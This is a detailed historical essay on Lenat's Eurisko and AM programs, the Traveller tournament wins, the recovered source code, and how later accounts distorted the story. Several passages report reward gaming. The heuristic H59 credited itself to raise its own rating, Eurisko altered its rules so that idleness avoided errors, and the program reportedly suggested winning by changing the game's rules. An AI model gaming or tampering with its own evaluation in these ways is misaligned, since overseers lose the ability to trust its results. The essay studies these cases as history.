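In the same paper, Lenat wrote that the new rules for the 1982 tournament had created more loopholes than they closed, and that one of these involved a ship which, when damaged, fired on itself and sank so as not to reduce the fleet's overall agility. He published this in 1983, so the account above is wrong to treat the story of the self-sinking ships as a late recollection from 2009. The earlier date makes it much more likely that the tournament rules rewarded a fleet's agility and allowed such a move, though Lenat did not say whether any ship sank itself in a match.

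### Which fields suit a discovery program

Lenat used Eurisko's work in eight fields to list conditions that a field should meet before anyone sets a program to make discoveries in it.

Lenat argued that until a program can match the breadth of human insight and analogy, it should work in fields people have explored as little as possible, instead of searching familiar ones for things people missed. He gave the same advice to anyone who only wanted to study how discovery works, because in an old field the standard notation already contains much of the answer. AM, for example, had started with the idea of a bag, a collection that can hold the same item more than once. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to addition (3 + 3 needs two threes), so Lenat attached little significance to AM's later discovery of arithmetic.

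The program must also be able to run experiments, either directly or in a simulation. Exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, is almost unexplored, but a program can't run experiments in it. Simulations also limit what a program can discover, so one that experiments in a Newtonian simulator may rediscover Newton's laws but will never get to Einstein's. This limit did no harm in Traveller because the tournament used the same rules as the simulator. If Lenat had typed them in correctly, exploiting a flaw in them would win real matches as well as simulated ones.

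There should be more possibilities than a person could check, but good ones should not be too rare. In chip design, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. If it had been one in a billion, the task would have been hopeless in the 1980s, and if it had been one in five, Lenat wrote, nobody would need an AI program.

Lenat also wanted a field with many kinds of objects and operations, and with good heuristics but no good algorithms. Some heuristics should suggest ideas, others rule out bad ones early, and others judge the results. An algorithm could do one or two of these jobs, but if it could do all three, heuristics would be unnecessary. Finally, the notation had to suit the operations that alter and combine ideas, as Eurisko's small slots did.

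Besides Traveller, Eurisko was best suited to designing three-dimensional chips, which Lenat worked on with James Gibbons, a Stanford professor. Eurisko generated a device, worked out its output for each input, checked whether it recognised the function and rated the result. It began with regions of treated silicon and electric fields, and quickly reinvented a standard transistor and the diode because both were short expressions in the language Lenat had given it. Gibbons thought this level was too low, so the group moved up to the paths that current can take. Heuristics favouring symmetry then led to a device made of seven regions of material that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time. As its designs grew to dozens or hundreds of parts, Eurisko split its slot for parts into separate slots for gates, wires and so on.

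Mathematics went less well. Lenat, Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon had condensed AM's 243 heuristics into 50, and Eurisko used them to repeat many of AM's results, but it found no powerful new heuristics for the subject. The three fields compare as follows:

| Condition | Traveller fleets | Three-dimensional chips | Elementary mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little explored | Yes, the contest rules dated from 1981 | Yes | No |
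| Open to experiment by computer | Yes | Yes, but someone still has to build the device | Yes |
| Too large to search exhaustively | About 10^50 designs for one ship | Over 10,000 hours of search | Yes |
| Rich in heuristics, without a good algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes, but people already know many of the heuristics |
| Notation that suits the operations | Yes, according to Lenat | Yes, after the change of level | Doubtful for finding new heuristics |

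Lenat pointed out that the two fields that best met his conditions were also the two in which Eurisko had found both valuable concepts and useful heuristics. He called the argument "admittedly circular", because he had derived the conditions from these same results. He wrote that only future work could test the conditions.

Some of Lenat's other results fit the list less well. In mathematics, a fifth of the new concepts were interesting. At that rate, an AI program should be unnecessary, but Eurisko's heuristics had already filtered those concepts, so the rate among unfiltered candidates was probably lower. His simulation of evolving animals also produced useful heuristics easily. One was to change an animal's alertness to nearby predators whenever its ability to fight changed.

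The failure in mathematics is also ambiguous. Lenat suggested that either great minds had left little to find or he had organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly, and a single run cannot show which explanation is right. Go may be a better test, since it seems to meet every condition except being little explored, and Eurisko never played it very well. But the person who supplied the strategies did not know the rules of Go, so the weak play could have other causes.

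To test the list properly, Lenat would have had to pick several new fields, predict from the list which ones would go well, and run the program on all of them. He planned instead to concentrate on chip design, the field that best met the conditions. Another success there would have shown that Eurisko could do well in a suitable field, but not that it would fail in an unsuitable one.

### Ritchie and Hanna's criticism of AM

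In August 1984 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, by Ritchie and Hanna. They argued that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, so other researchers had no stable base to build on. They used AM as an example of a program with impressive performance and "somewhat obscure" techniques.

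AM was a prominent target for criticism. Ritchie (1991) recalled in *Learning from am* that it had seemed to give a very positive answer to the old question of whether computers can make original discoveries. If readers could not tell from the thesis how AM worked, they could not tell whether its discoveries came from its general heuristics or from details that Lenat had left out.

The thesis presented AM as a simple loop that took the best task and ran the relevant heuristics. Ritchie and Hanna doubted that the real program was so simple. Some rules, for instance, applied only after others had failed, and the thesis did not explain how AM detected this. Lenat replied that AM ran the rules for each task twice and kept a detailed trace of what had happened. He insisted that the loop was as he had described it, and that the complexity lay in some of the rules. He conceded that AM had only about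 150 separate rules, some of them very large. The thesis listed 243 because he had often split one block of code into several rules when he wrote it up.

By October 1982 Lenat knew of the criticism. He accepted that the thesis was sloppy in places and strongly agreed with the call for better reporting, but wished the critics had dissected someone else's program. He also noted that they had usually guessed correctly how AM worked, and took this as a sign that the thesis was not too sloppy. This is a weak defence, because a reader who has to guess cannot know which guesses are right without asking the author or seeing the code.

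Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, made a related complaint in an online discussion. He called AM a success because its behaviour was interesting and novel, but a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. That is a little too harsh, since Lenat had restarted AM twice with an extra heuristic to see what changed. But both trials concerned why AM slowed down, and neither involved removing anything from the program to find out why it had worked.

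### Lenat and Brown's answer

Lenat and John Seely Brown of Xerox PARC replied in the same issue. Their article devotes less space to defending the thesis than to a new explanation of AM's success, which Lenat had also set out in the Eurisko paper.

AM stored each mathematical concept as a small Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The program for sets of sets checked that the thing was a set and that each of its elements was a set. To generalise this concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places, which produced a test for lists of lists, also a sensible concept. AM could do this without understanding either concept. It altered short programs, treated each new program as the definition of a concept, and then looked for examples.

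This works only if a large share of short programs define something worthwhile. Suppose a definition is a string of symbols, each chosen from ten. Random choice would produce a particular four-symbol definition once in 10,000 tries, but a particular twelve-symbol definition only once in a trillion. AM did much better than random choice because it started from good definitions and had heuristics to guide it, but longer definitions were still harder to improve. Lisp can express many common mathematical ideas in a line or two. Once AM's definitions had grown to half a page, its changes rarely produced anything useful.

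Lenat wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked more "like a fluke". He credited John McCarthy, who invented Lisp, and Alonzo Church, who invented the mathematics behind it. In 1976 he had assumed that a program could discover heuristics by the same methods as mathematical concepts. He now thought that heuristics were like most other subjects and that mathematics was unusually easy.

This is a large concession, because if AM depended on a lucky match between Lisp and mathematics, its results were poor evidence that the same heuristics would make discoveries elsewhere. Lenat and Brown also admitted that the code for apparently minor notions, such as "similar to" and "not often", contained much mathematical knowledge, which they said they had not realised until they wrote the article. Lenat had left that code out of the thesis because it was so short, but it was part of the reason AM worked.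 This largely supports Ritchie and Hanna, who had complained that readers could not tell which parts of the program produced its results. Lenat and Brown rejected some of their points as misreadings, but agreed that others identified real inconsistencies and that Lenat should have supplied the code.

Lenat and Brown still defended the method, calling the body of heuristics AM's source of power and arguing that Eurisko had recovered AM's advantage by splitting heuristics into small slots. But their new explanation, that a program makes discoveries when its notation suits the field, is hard to test because any success or failure can be attributed to the notation afterward. A test would have to measure the match in advance, for example by making a few hundred random changes to existing definitions and counting how many of the results still made sense.

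### From Eurisko to Cyc

In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form a computer could use. Later accounts present Cyc as the lesson he drew from Eurisko, but his writings up to August 1983 suggest he drew a different one.

In the Eurisko paper, which he revised in October 1982, Lenat planned to design chips, find new kinds of slots and monitor how well the notation matched the operations. He did not propose to give the program common sense, and he considered its lack of common sense an advantage in Traveller. A short version of *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* appeared at a conference in August 1983. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), Lenat and his co-author were then trying to get Eurisko to extend its own vocabulary of slots as it entered new fields. The full article of 1984 was still positive about Eurisko's approach,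 comparing it to a new generation of perceptrons (early neural networks), with concepts and heuristics in place of simple weighted links.

The change is visible in the first published case for Cyc. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote that large programs were limited because they failed in situations their builders had not foreseen and because adding knowledge to them took too much labour. They argued that machine learning was one of several elegant solutions that had trouble "scaling up" because the programs knew too little about the world, and they cited Lenat and Brown's article among the work that had convinced them of this. Lenat therefore connected Eurisko with Cyc within a year or so of starting Cyc, but as one item in a list that also included other people's work on programming and language.

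Lenat and colleagues based their remedy on the view that people learn new things by comparing them with things they already know, so the more they know, the more easily they learn. A doctor with no ideas left might think of a disease as an enemy and borrow a tactic from warfare, such as containment. A program could do this only if it knew about both medicine and war. Existing knowledge also made it easier to type in new knowledge by copying and editing a unit, as Lenat had done with the energy gun, because a system with more units is more likely to contain a close match.

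Lenat (1995) told the story more firmly, recalling that in the early 1980s his group had been pessimistic while others were enthusiastic about AI. In his account, programs could learn only at the fringe of what they already knew, so someone had to "prime the pump" by writing about a million statements by hand. He and Mary Shepherd started in 1984, "knowing we had little chance of success". This reasoning matches the 1985 article. Lenat may already have been pessimistic in 1982, but the pessimism is hard to find in the Eurisko paper, which reports "more and more success" and looks forward to the next tournament.

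By then others were describing Eurisko as a dead end. According to *Lenat's creativity* (1993), a discussion article in *Pragmatics & Cognition*, Lenat had concluded that AM and Eurisko ultimately failed as systems for creative discovery.

Traveller became part of the explanation later still. *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), a magazine profile drawing on Lenat's recollections, describes Eurisko producing some ridiculous strategies each night and Lenat steering it back towards practical ones each morning, lending it "a little common sense". An obituary, *Douglas B. Lenat*, also traces Cyc to Eurisko's need for human judgement.

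The morning reviews did happen, but Lenat drew no conclusion about common sense from them in the 1983 paper. The two views are compatible, since ignorance of real navies could help a program invent strange fleets but make it harder for the program to judge which were good. Lenat emphasised the first effect just after winning two tournaments, and the second after decades of work on Cyc.

### Whether he saw a lesson about exploitable goals

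The fleets and H59 each scored highly under a set of rules without doing what the rules' author had wanted. Lenat considered the fleets a success because he wanted to win the tournament, but he treated H59 as a bug because he wanted Eurisko to produce useful heuristics.

Lenat reported the Traveller fleets and H59, the heuristic that credited itself, in the same paper but did not compare them. He included H59 among Eurisko's results on heuristics and did not return to it in his conclusions. His conditions for a suitable field require heuristics that judge the program's discoveries, but do not mention that the program might mislead or tamper with those heuristics.

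Lenat came close to a general point twice. He described H59's trick as a "generic type" of fault, which is why he built a protected layer instead of just deleting the heuristic. He also remarked that the 1982 rule changes had opened more loopholes than they closed, which would apply to many attempts to patch a set of rules. But he made the first point only about programs that can edit themselves and the second only about a game.

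In 1998 Lenat recalled another fault of the same kind. He had often come in to find that Eurisko had stopped working during the night. It had changed its own rules so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and had then avoided errors by doing nothing until morning. He solved this by adding a heuristic that forbade it and that Eurisko could not modify.

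## How much the program did, and what the recovered code shows

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for winning the Traveller tournament and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. The split is best known from the 1983 paper, but it already appears in the journal version of *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat 1982), which he seems to have written before the second tournament. It is therefore an estimate for the 1981 fleet, and there is no separate figure for 1982.

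According to the 1983 paper, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules, and recognised why most of them mattered. Lenat credited himself with recognising why the rest mattered and with his morning corrections. The rest presumably included the fighter that served as its own carrier, since he wrote elsewhere that Eurisko had not seen its significance.

He based the percentages on this reviewing, so they may leave out the matches he played himself and everything he had typed in before the search began.

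If neither could have won alone, it isn't obvious how to turn their contributions into percentages. Game theorists often use the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. Here, whichever joins second adds the whole win, so Lenat and Eurisko each get 50%. Lenat's 60% is a rough judgement that he did somewhat more than the program. He was writing for AI researchers, which gave him some reason to credit Eurisko generously.

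The papers are sometimes vague about who took each step. Lenat wrote that the usefulness of the lifeboat ship "was apprehended" after a simulated battle, without saying whether he or Eurisko noticed it. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, he wrote that the heuristic R7 "caused us to consider" using warships as fuel tenders, which sounds like people applying a rule of thumb. The 1982 article says that Eurisko found the fleet's tricks "working with the author", but the corresponding sentence in the 1983 paper omits those words.

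The 1982 article also gives roughly 500 hours of processor time for the search for the first fleet, so the 1,300 hours in the 1983 paper probably include later work, such as the second fleet. At one review every 12 hours, Lenat went through the results about 42 times before the 1981 tournament. If Johnson's figure of 10,000 battles is right, Eurisko ran about 240 battles between reviews. Eurisko therefore did a lot of work unsupervised, but Lenat also had many chances to steer it.

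### Whether plain simulation would have been enough

Some Traveller players think Eurisko's main contribution was speed. In Pete's thread, one argues that the program did not have to optimise fleets, because if it could run battles quickly, its user would soon see trends and could adjust the designs by hand. Another suggests a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to designs, keeps the most successful and repeats. Neither method needs a program that learns heuristics.

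Lenat thought a systematic or random search was unlikely to succeed because there were so many possible fleets. This is a good objection to picking whole designs at random, but a genetic algorithm changes existing designs a little at a time. If a ship has 50 parameters with ten possible values each, there are 450 ways to change one parameter, and a program could try each of them 22 times in 10,000 battles.

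A search like this has more trouble when two changes help only in combination. There are 99,225 ways to change two parameters at once, about ten times the number of battles Eurisko ran. Heuristics would be most valuable here, because they could suggest which parameters to change together. Lenat saw this in his simulation of evolving animals, where one offspring had thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears all at once. That simulation is also his only direct comparison of random and guided changes, and he gave no figures.

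The main ships in the 1981 fleet could well have come from single changes, since their armour, agility and weapons shifted gradually. That is less likely for the lifeboat ship and the ship designed to kill it. The lifeboat first appeared in an otherwise terrible fleet, so a program that kept only winning fleets might have discarded it. The lifeboat killer was useful only if the enemy also had a lifeboat.

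These specialist ships also needed better tactics. A player in Pete's thread describes a simulator he had partly written, which puts every armed ship in the battle line and picks targets at random. The Cisors and Quellers would look useless in a simulator with such crude tactics, and the search would probably drop them.

A plain search might therefore have found a fleet good enough for the first five rounds in 1981, since Lenat did not rely on his specialist ships until the final. It is harder to judge whether such a fleet could have won the final. The runner-up had designed a similar fleet, apparently without Eurisko, but it had no specialist ships. Those few odd ships may have been Eurisko's most distinctive contribution, if the program itself identified their value.

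Even a plain simulator would have been a big advantage at the time. The player who has partly written one says it cannot run a full round of combat. Another gave a similar job to a team of undergraduates, who found it too difficult. Players disagree about how much an ordinary entrant could have done by computer in 1981. One doubts that a home computer with 48 kilobytes of memory could have handled the thousands of simulations needed. Another points out that spreadsheets already existed. The tournament booklet recommended an adding machine and suggested programming a home computer. But few entrants would have had a Xerox 1100 to run for 500 hours.

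Lenat may also have won partly because he, or his computer, did far more preparation than anyone else. A player in the thread recalls a friend who once spent only 60% of his budget, thinking that would be enough. The player also doubts that many people were willing to spend weeks calculating before a game.

### What the two wins add

The best evidence in Eurisko's favour is that Lenat, who was not an experienced player, won twice, under different rules. He says that nobody else connected with the program had played before the 1981 tournament either, and that there were no practice rounds. One player in Pete's thread suspects that a gaming club gave Lenat enthusiastic help, but offers no evidence.

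Lenat won twelve matches in a row. If each had been an even contest, the chance of this would have been 1 in 4,096, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The fleets must have been much better than most of the others, and something had to make up for his lack of experience.

The simulator could have been responsible, though, since a person who knows nothing about a game can still learn which designs win by watching thousands of battles. The second win is better evidence of the program's contribution than the first, because the new fleet was nearly the opposite of the old one, and a few tricks picked up from players in 1981 would not have been enough. But a simulator can also test designs under new rules once someone enters them, so the second win does not show that the learned heuristics were needed.

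### Attempts to check the program

Lenat's thesis named AM's four files and told anyone who wanted to "steal AM" to take them all, but he was much more protective of Eurisko. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that people who asked him for the programs in recent decades heard that he had not kept a copy. Some readers began to suspect that Eurisko had never worked as described, or that Lenat had done most of its work by hand.

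Colleagues at Stanford assessed the project while it was still running. Hayes-Roth wrote a three-page report, *Review of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* (May 1983), with Michael Genesereth and Edward Feigenbaum as contributors. The university's archives hold it in a folder of reviews of the Heuristic Programming Project, the Stanford group to which Lenat belonged. The review was therefore internal, and is unlikely to have included an independent attempt to repeat his results.

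Later in the 1980s, Kenneth Haase of MIT reimplemented Eurisko as a program called Cyrano. He deliberately changed parts of the design and worked mainly on mathematical concepts, so Cyrano could help show whether Lenat's general approach was sound, but not whether the original program had designed the Traveller fleets.

### How the code came to light

Lenat died on 31 August 2023. That November a programmer known as White_Flame was discussing the AM thesis online and went back to the passage about stealing the program. "AM" is too common a string to search for, but the thesis also gave file names such as TOP6, CON6 and UTIL6. A search for these led to SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's archive of files from the Stanford AI Laboratory.

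The archive contained Lenat's directories, including AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller. Earlier searches had missed them because they were password-protected until his death. Lenat may have been telling the truth when he said he had no copy, since the surviving copy was in an archive that someone else maintained.

In 2024 another programmer, seveno4, got Eurisko running in Medley Interlisp, a modern continuation of the Lisp system that Xerox used. White_Flame reports that this took "almost no changes". To run the program, a user compiles and loads a file called EUR, then starts Eurisko with one command. A number from 0 to 100 sets how much it prints about what it is doing. Lenat's log from March 1981 begins with a similar setting, at 23.

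AM's files need more care. white-flame notes in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* that one of them, CON6, is much newer than the rest. Another was split in two after Lenat wrote the thesis. The archive also has older versions of CON6, and reproducing the discoveries in the thesis may require one of them.

### What the recovered files show

The files show that Eurisko existed, despite suspicions that it did not. By 20 March 1981 a version was running, working on its own heuristics and recording what it did. A message to Lenat dated 18 February 1981, less than five months before the first tournament, calls Eurisko a "system-to-be"; it is preserved in *eXTRA stuff about the recent IJCAI paper* (1981). The term probably referred to the full planned system, since one of the units in the 1983 paper dates from April 1979.

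Lenat's log of that run also gives some idea of how good Eurisko's unsupervised work was. In the first few tasks, it looked for examples of numerical concepts and found 200 perfect squares and 78 primes. It then tried to make more specialised versions of a heuristic, H1, and of several kinds of slot. Before Lenat first interrupted it, during task 118, it had made 17 such attempts. Eight failed, and the other nine produced these units:

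| New unit | What Eurisko changed |
|---|---|
| H1-1 | The wording of the rule's short description |
| H1-2 | The name of a rule in the action that proposes tasks |
| H1-3 | The name of a rule in the action that makes and rates conjectures |
| H1-4 | A number controlling when a message is printed, from 13 to 9 |
| H1-5 | The quick relevance test, which now looked only for direct applications |
| Abbrev-1 | The unit's Worth, from 300 to 26 |
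| Abbrev-2 | The unit's Worth, from 300 to 283 |
| Worth-1 | The unit's Worth, from 300 to 272 |
| Worth-2 | The unit's class, from slots in general to a narrower class |

Three of the nine were copies with a different rating. Of the H1 variants, only H1-5 changed the conditions under which the rule would run. According to the log, Eurisko chose at random which slot to change, and most of these changes could not have improved anything.

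This fits Lenat's claim that he had to weed out bad heuristics, but it is weak evidence about the fleets. The run came before he typed in the Traveller units, and it covered only a short stretch of work. Random changes were also likely to be more useful in ship design than in rules, because changing a ship's armour affects how it fares in battle, while a new version of a rule may differ only in its description.

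It is not yet clear from the files whether the surviving program could design a fleet. White_Flame puts a question mark after "Traveller" in the account's title and explains that the Traveller and Eurisko files are less clearly separated than those for AM. At least one of them, Housman's draft of rule changes, contains no program code. Neither White_Flame's account nor the instructions for the running version mentions the 146 Traveller units, the battle simulator, H59 or the protected layer.

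H59 is the least likely of these to be in the source files, because Eurisko made it during a run. A Lisp system on a Xerox machine could save all of its memory as a single image, including every unit the program had created. If Lenat saved his work that way, H59 would have been in the image and not in the code he had typed. The Traveller search ran on Xerox 1100s, while SAILDART preserves files from a different computer. Lenat was a consultant at Xerox PARC and may also have left some of his work there.

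No such image has surfaced. If it is lost, the fleet-design heuristics that Eurisko learned, their Worth ratings and the records of simulated battles are probably lost too. These units, with their MyCreator slots, would be the best evidence of who had which idea. The Traveller units that Lenat typed in had a better chance of surviving, provided he copied them to the laboratory's computer. The protected layer, which he wrote by hand, also had a better chance, but only if the surviving version is recent enough to include it.

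Running the old program again may not recreate H59, because random choices affect what Eurisko creates. Even a hundred runs without it would not show that Lenat had made it up. It would be easier to write a rule that does what H59 did, add it to the running program and see whether its Worth climbs towards 999. This would test whether the loophole was real, though not whether Eurisko had found it without help.

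### An experiment to separate the contributions

No 2025 or 2026 rerun or reconstruction of the Traveller search has turned up. If the original units are missing, anyone rerunning the search would have to rebuild them. The 1983 paper lists all 146 by name but prints only two in full, so most of their contents would have to come from the rulebooks.

With a working simulator, it would be possible to compare several ways of searching. Each would start from Lenat's fleet of 20 large ships and have 10,000 battles to improve it:

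| Method | Learns heuristics | A person reviews results |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes, keeping the winner | No | No |
| Genetic algorithm with many different fleets | No | No |
| Person adjusting fleets by hand | No | Yes |
| Eurisko running alone | Yes | No |
| Eurisko with a review every 240 battles | Yes | Yes |

The limit should be the number of battles rather than time, because a modern computer would simulate them much faster than a Xerox 1100. Each method would need many runs, since one lucky discovery, such as the lifeboat, could decide the result of a single run.

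The finished fleets should then fight opponents that none of the methods had encountered. These could include conventional fleets of 20 large ships, heavily armoured fleets like the runner-up's, and the 1981 fleet itself. Draws would need a separate count, because a player in Pete's thread calculates that two copies of the 1981 fleet would reach a stalemate after about 65 rounds, when repairs keep pace with damage.

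Suppose Eurisko with a reviewer won 90% of these battles, Eurisko alone won 50%, and a person using only the simulator won 85%. The learned heuristics would have added 5 percentage points to what a person could do without them, and the 40% of the credit that Lenat gave Eurisko would look too high. If the person with only the simulator won 50%, the heuristics would have made a large difference. Comparing Eurisko alone with the genetic algorithm would show whether its heuristics were better than ordinary mutation and selection.

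Finding suitable reviewers is difficult because anyone interested enough to take part probably knows that small, heavily armoured ships won. The experiment could use reviewers who have never heard of Eurisko, or change the rules so that the 1981 fleet no longer does well. Every method should use the same tactics in the simulator, and the whole comparison should be repeated with better tactics, in case crude ones hide the value of the specialist ships.

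Experimenters could run a further test based on the second tournament. After a search under the 1981 rules, they would raise the technology level to 13, ban repairs and make two copies of Eurisko, one with the heuristics it had learned about fleets and one without. If the first copy needed 1,000 battles to find a winning fleet and the second needed 8,000, Lenat would have been right that the program's experience in 1981 helped it in 1982. If both needed about the same number, the simulator and the units he had typed in would be enough to explain the quick second search.

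## How later accounts changed the story

Most of Lenat's 1981 ships were slow and heavily armoured, and most of his 1982 ships were fast and had no armour. Later accounts variously describe the winning ships as agile, stationary, lightly armoured or defenceless. They also change how much of the work Lenat did, how big the achievement was and what H59 did. Journalists, players and AI researchers all contributed to these changes, and some seem to have come from Lenat himself.

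### How the ships lost their armour

Johnson, who interviewed Lenat for his 1984 profile, described the 1981 fleet almost exactly as the 1983 paper does. His one small slip was calling the lifeboat ship "unarmed" where Lenat had written "unarmored"; the Wasp on the 1981 list has a large missile battery. Johnson reported that Eurisko's heuristics also worked under the new rules, but he did not describe the 1982 ships, so his readers don't learn that the second fleet was nearly the opposite of the first.

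Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) accurately describes a "strange-looking fleet" in 1981 and a "very different fleet" in 1982, but gives no details of the ships.

In the 1995 discussion by Munn and colleagues, Aaron DaMommio recalled a magazine article in which all of Eurisko's ships were identical, so that losing one cost the fleet some firepower but no special ability. Mark Clark, who had the printed list, replied that the fleet was not uniform. Most of the ships were alike (75 of 96), but DaMommio's version leaves out the specialist ships that Lenat relied on in the final.

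MIT Technology Review's *AI Reboots* (March 2002) made a bigger change. It describes Eurisko defeating "lumbering battleships" in 1981 with "a fleet of agile little spacecraft no one else had envisioned". This has the agility backwards, since most of the opposing ships were fairly agile and most of Lenat's had an agility of 2 out of 6. The runner-up also brought a similar fleet, so someone else had envisioned one.

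Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), from the same spring, describes "pesky flotillas of lightly armed ships". This is half right, since the individual weapons were small, but each Eurisko-class ship probably fired 324 missiles per round.

The most surprising version came from Lenat himself, who told Gladwell in 2009 that Eurisko had spent the budget on a huge swarm of small vessels, which he compared to P.T. boats. He said they had "powerful weapons" but could not move or defend themselves, and that a single hit would sink them. The comparison is also odd, because P.T. boats were torpedo boats known for their speed.

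The main online encyclopedia entry on Eurisko describes a fleet of "stationary, lightly armored ships with many small weapons" and cites Gladwell's article. The weapons are correct, but the 1981 fleet list, which the entry also cites, contradicts "stationary" and "lightly armored". "Lightly armored" does not match Lenat's words to Gladwell either. Johnson had used that phrase for the opponents' ships, so an editor may have applied it to the wrong side.

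Since 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept a public list of cases of "specification gaming", in which an AI system meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. Her entry on the fleets attributes their two tournament wins to loopholes and gives stationary, defenceless ships as its example.

| Fleet or account | Armour | Speed | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ships in 1981 | 18 points | Slow, agility 2 | Many small missile batteries |
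| Most ships in 1982 | None | Very fast | No large ones |
| MIT Technology Review, on 1981 | Not mentioned | Agile | Not mentioned |
| Lenat to Gladwell, on 1981 | None | Immobile | Powerful |
| Encyclopedia entry, on 1981 | Light | Stationary | Many small ones |
| Krakovna's list, on the two wins | None | Stationary | Not mentioned |

### Whether Lenat mixed up his two fleets

The agile craft in the MIT Technology Review article are probably the 1982 ships with the wrong date. They could also be the Wasps, which had an agility of 6 and were something no other entrant had brought. But Lenat had only seven Wasps, and he won the final without any manoeuvring, by threatening to use one.

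Lenat's description to Gladwell is harder to trace. The lack of mobility fits the 1981 fleet and the lack of armour fits the 1982 fleet, but neither is known to have lacked both. He also told Gladwell that agility began to matter in the second tournament, so he had not simply swapped the years. If he merged the two fleets, he remembered the change in speed correctly but placed the missing armour a year too early.

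A merger does not explain the "powerful weapons", since experienced players jeered at both fleets for having practically no large ones. The lifeboat killer fits all three parts of the description. In the 1983 paper, Lenat wrote that it had no armour, the slowest possible engines and one enormous particle accelerator, and that normal ships would quickly destroy it. He may have remembered this unusual design and forgotten how few of these ships he had. But he also called them "monstrous hulks", which does not sound like a description of P.T. boats.

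Lenat may also have been remembering how the battles looked from the table. In a typical first exchange, the enemy's 20 ships sank about 15 of his. One hit from a huge spinal mount was often enough to sink a ship. The armour worked against lasers and other small weapons, but it is easier to remember 15 ships sinking than many laser hits that did no damage.

Some merging is therefore likely, but Lenat could have based most of this description on the 1981 fleet alone. The merging is much clearer in the encyclopedia entry, where Eurisko wins in 1982 by destroying its own ships, which allows it to keep "much the same strategy". Lenat contradicts this in his paper, where he writes that many of the best designs from 1981 had become illegal or useless.

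*Note to Self* observed in 2025 that people mix up the two fleets in casual conversation, yet it described the 1982 fleet as full of "light unarmoured fighters", where Lenat had written only of ships. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, a player disputed the magazine's claim that nobody else had thought of such a fleet. He was right to cite the runner-up, but wrong to say that the runner-up also had "agile little spacecraft", because those ships had heavy armour and low agility. The next player to reply described both of Lenat's fleets correctly.

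Accounts that leave out the armour make the program's solution look stranger, and further from anything a person would try, than it was. A swarm of defenceless boats could win only with enormous losses, which a human designer might be unwilling to accept. The real fleet also accepted losses, but its ships had the best armour the rules allowed, on cheap asteroid hulls, and the human runner-up had chosen heavy armour too.

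### Lenat's part in the work

Johnson printed Lenat's estimate that he deserved 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. Drexler also included the estimate, and used the tournament to illustrate "the power of a human/AI team". Drexler wrote that Lenat culled the program's designs each morning, whereas Lenat mentioned weeding out heuristics. Readers of either account would still know that a person had guided the program.

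Some players lost this information when they quoted Drexler. When Nick Munn copied the passage to a mailing list in June 1995, he began just after the sentence with the percentages. He summarized the earlier part himself, writing that Lenat had "trained" Eurisko to produce fleets and compare them in combat. A newsgroup message from July 1997, which a player reposted in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, includes the percentages but omits Drexler's name.

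Neither of the 2002 magazine articles mentions Lenat's contribution. He had typed the rules into Eurisko as 146 units, but the Stanford Magazine article says that Eurisko "parsed the rule book", which suggests that it read several hundred pages by itself.

Gladwell went further, writing that Lenat gave Eurisko no advice and did not steer its strategy. By Lenat's 1983 account, he supplied the starting fleet, then deleted some heuristics and rewarded others after each night's run. Gladwell also wrote that the program ran for about a month, ten hours a night, on a hundred computers at Xerox PARC. That is roughly 30,000 hours, about 23 times the 1,300 hours Lenat reported in his 1983 paper. This error makes the win look like a product of computing power, with less credit due to the heuristics and the reviewer.

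Some players defended Lenat by leaving his role out of the story. In the same thread, one complains that he had searched the rules for loopholes like a lawyer. Another answers that only the program did this, and that Lenat may not have known the tricks were exploits until someone told him. That can't be right, because Lenat explained the lifeboat tactic to his opponent in the 1981 final and wrote that he had recognised the importance of some discoveries when Eurisko had not.

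The 2016 *Wired* profile restored Lenat's part in the story, presenting his morning corrections as the common sense the program lacked. On the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, Alex_Altair, Swimmer963, cubefox and others also write that Lenat removed errors and unpromising heuristics, and that he sometimes added new heuristics. Lenat does not mention adding any in his own account of the Traveller reviews.

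A commenter in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the same forum, argues that even 40% was probably too much credit for Eurisko, because Lenat was promoting his software. The commenter cites a rule in AM that raised the priority of any task involving something the user had recently mentioned. The comparison is reasonable because Eurisko also gave users' requests a high priority. Lenat could therefore easily influence the search, but this evidence doesn't establish how often he did.

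### From winning a tournament to mastering a game

Lenat himself began the exaggeration when he called Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States after one six-round event. In 2009 a LessWrong member who wanted to reimplement Eurisko wrote that it had reportedly become world champion at a wargame. On the LessWrong wiki, Alex_Altair and colleagues call Eurisko "much more powerful than any other player". An online encyclopedia article about the tournament booklet calls the contest one of the first games that a computer mastered.

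Eurisko helped design the fleets, but Lenat played them in the tournament and talked his last opponent into resigning. "Mastery" also suggests an ability to keep winning against the best players, as chess programs do. Lenat's twelve wins show that his fleets were better than his opponents', but not whether the program could have handled a battle against a skilled player with an equally good fleet.

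Some additions are hard to check because they rest on Lenat's memory. He told *Wired* that Eurisko had once suggested he could win the game by changing the rules. If true, this would be an early example of a program trying to alter the test instead of passing it. His account is technically believable because he had stored the game's rules in the same kind of units that Eurisko edited elsewhere. A heuristic could, for instance, have raised the number of guns allowed on a ship, and the resulting fleet would have won simulated battles but been illegal in the tournament.

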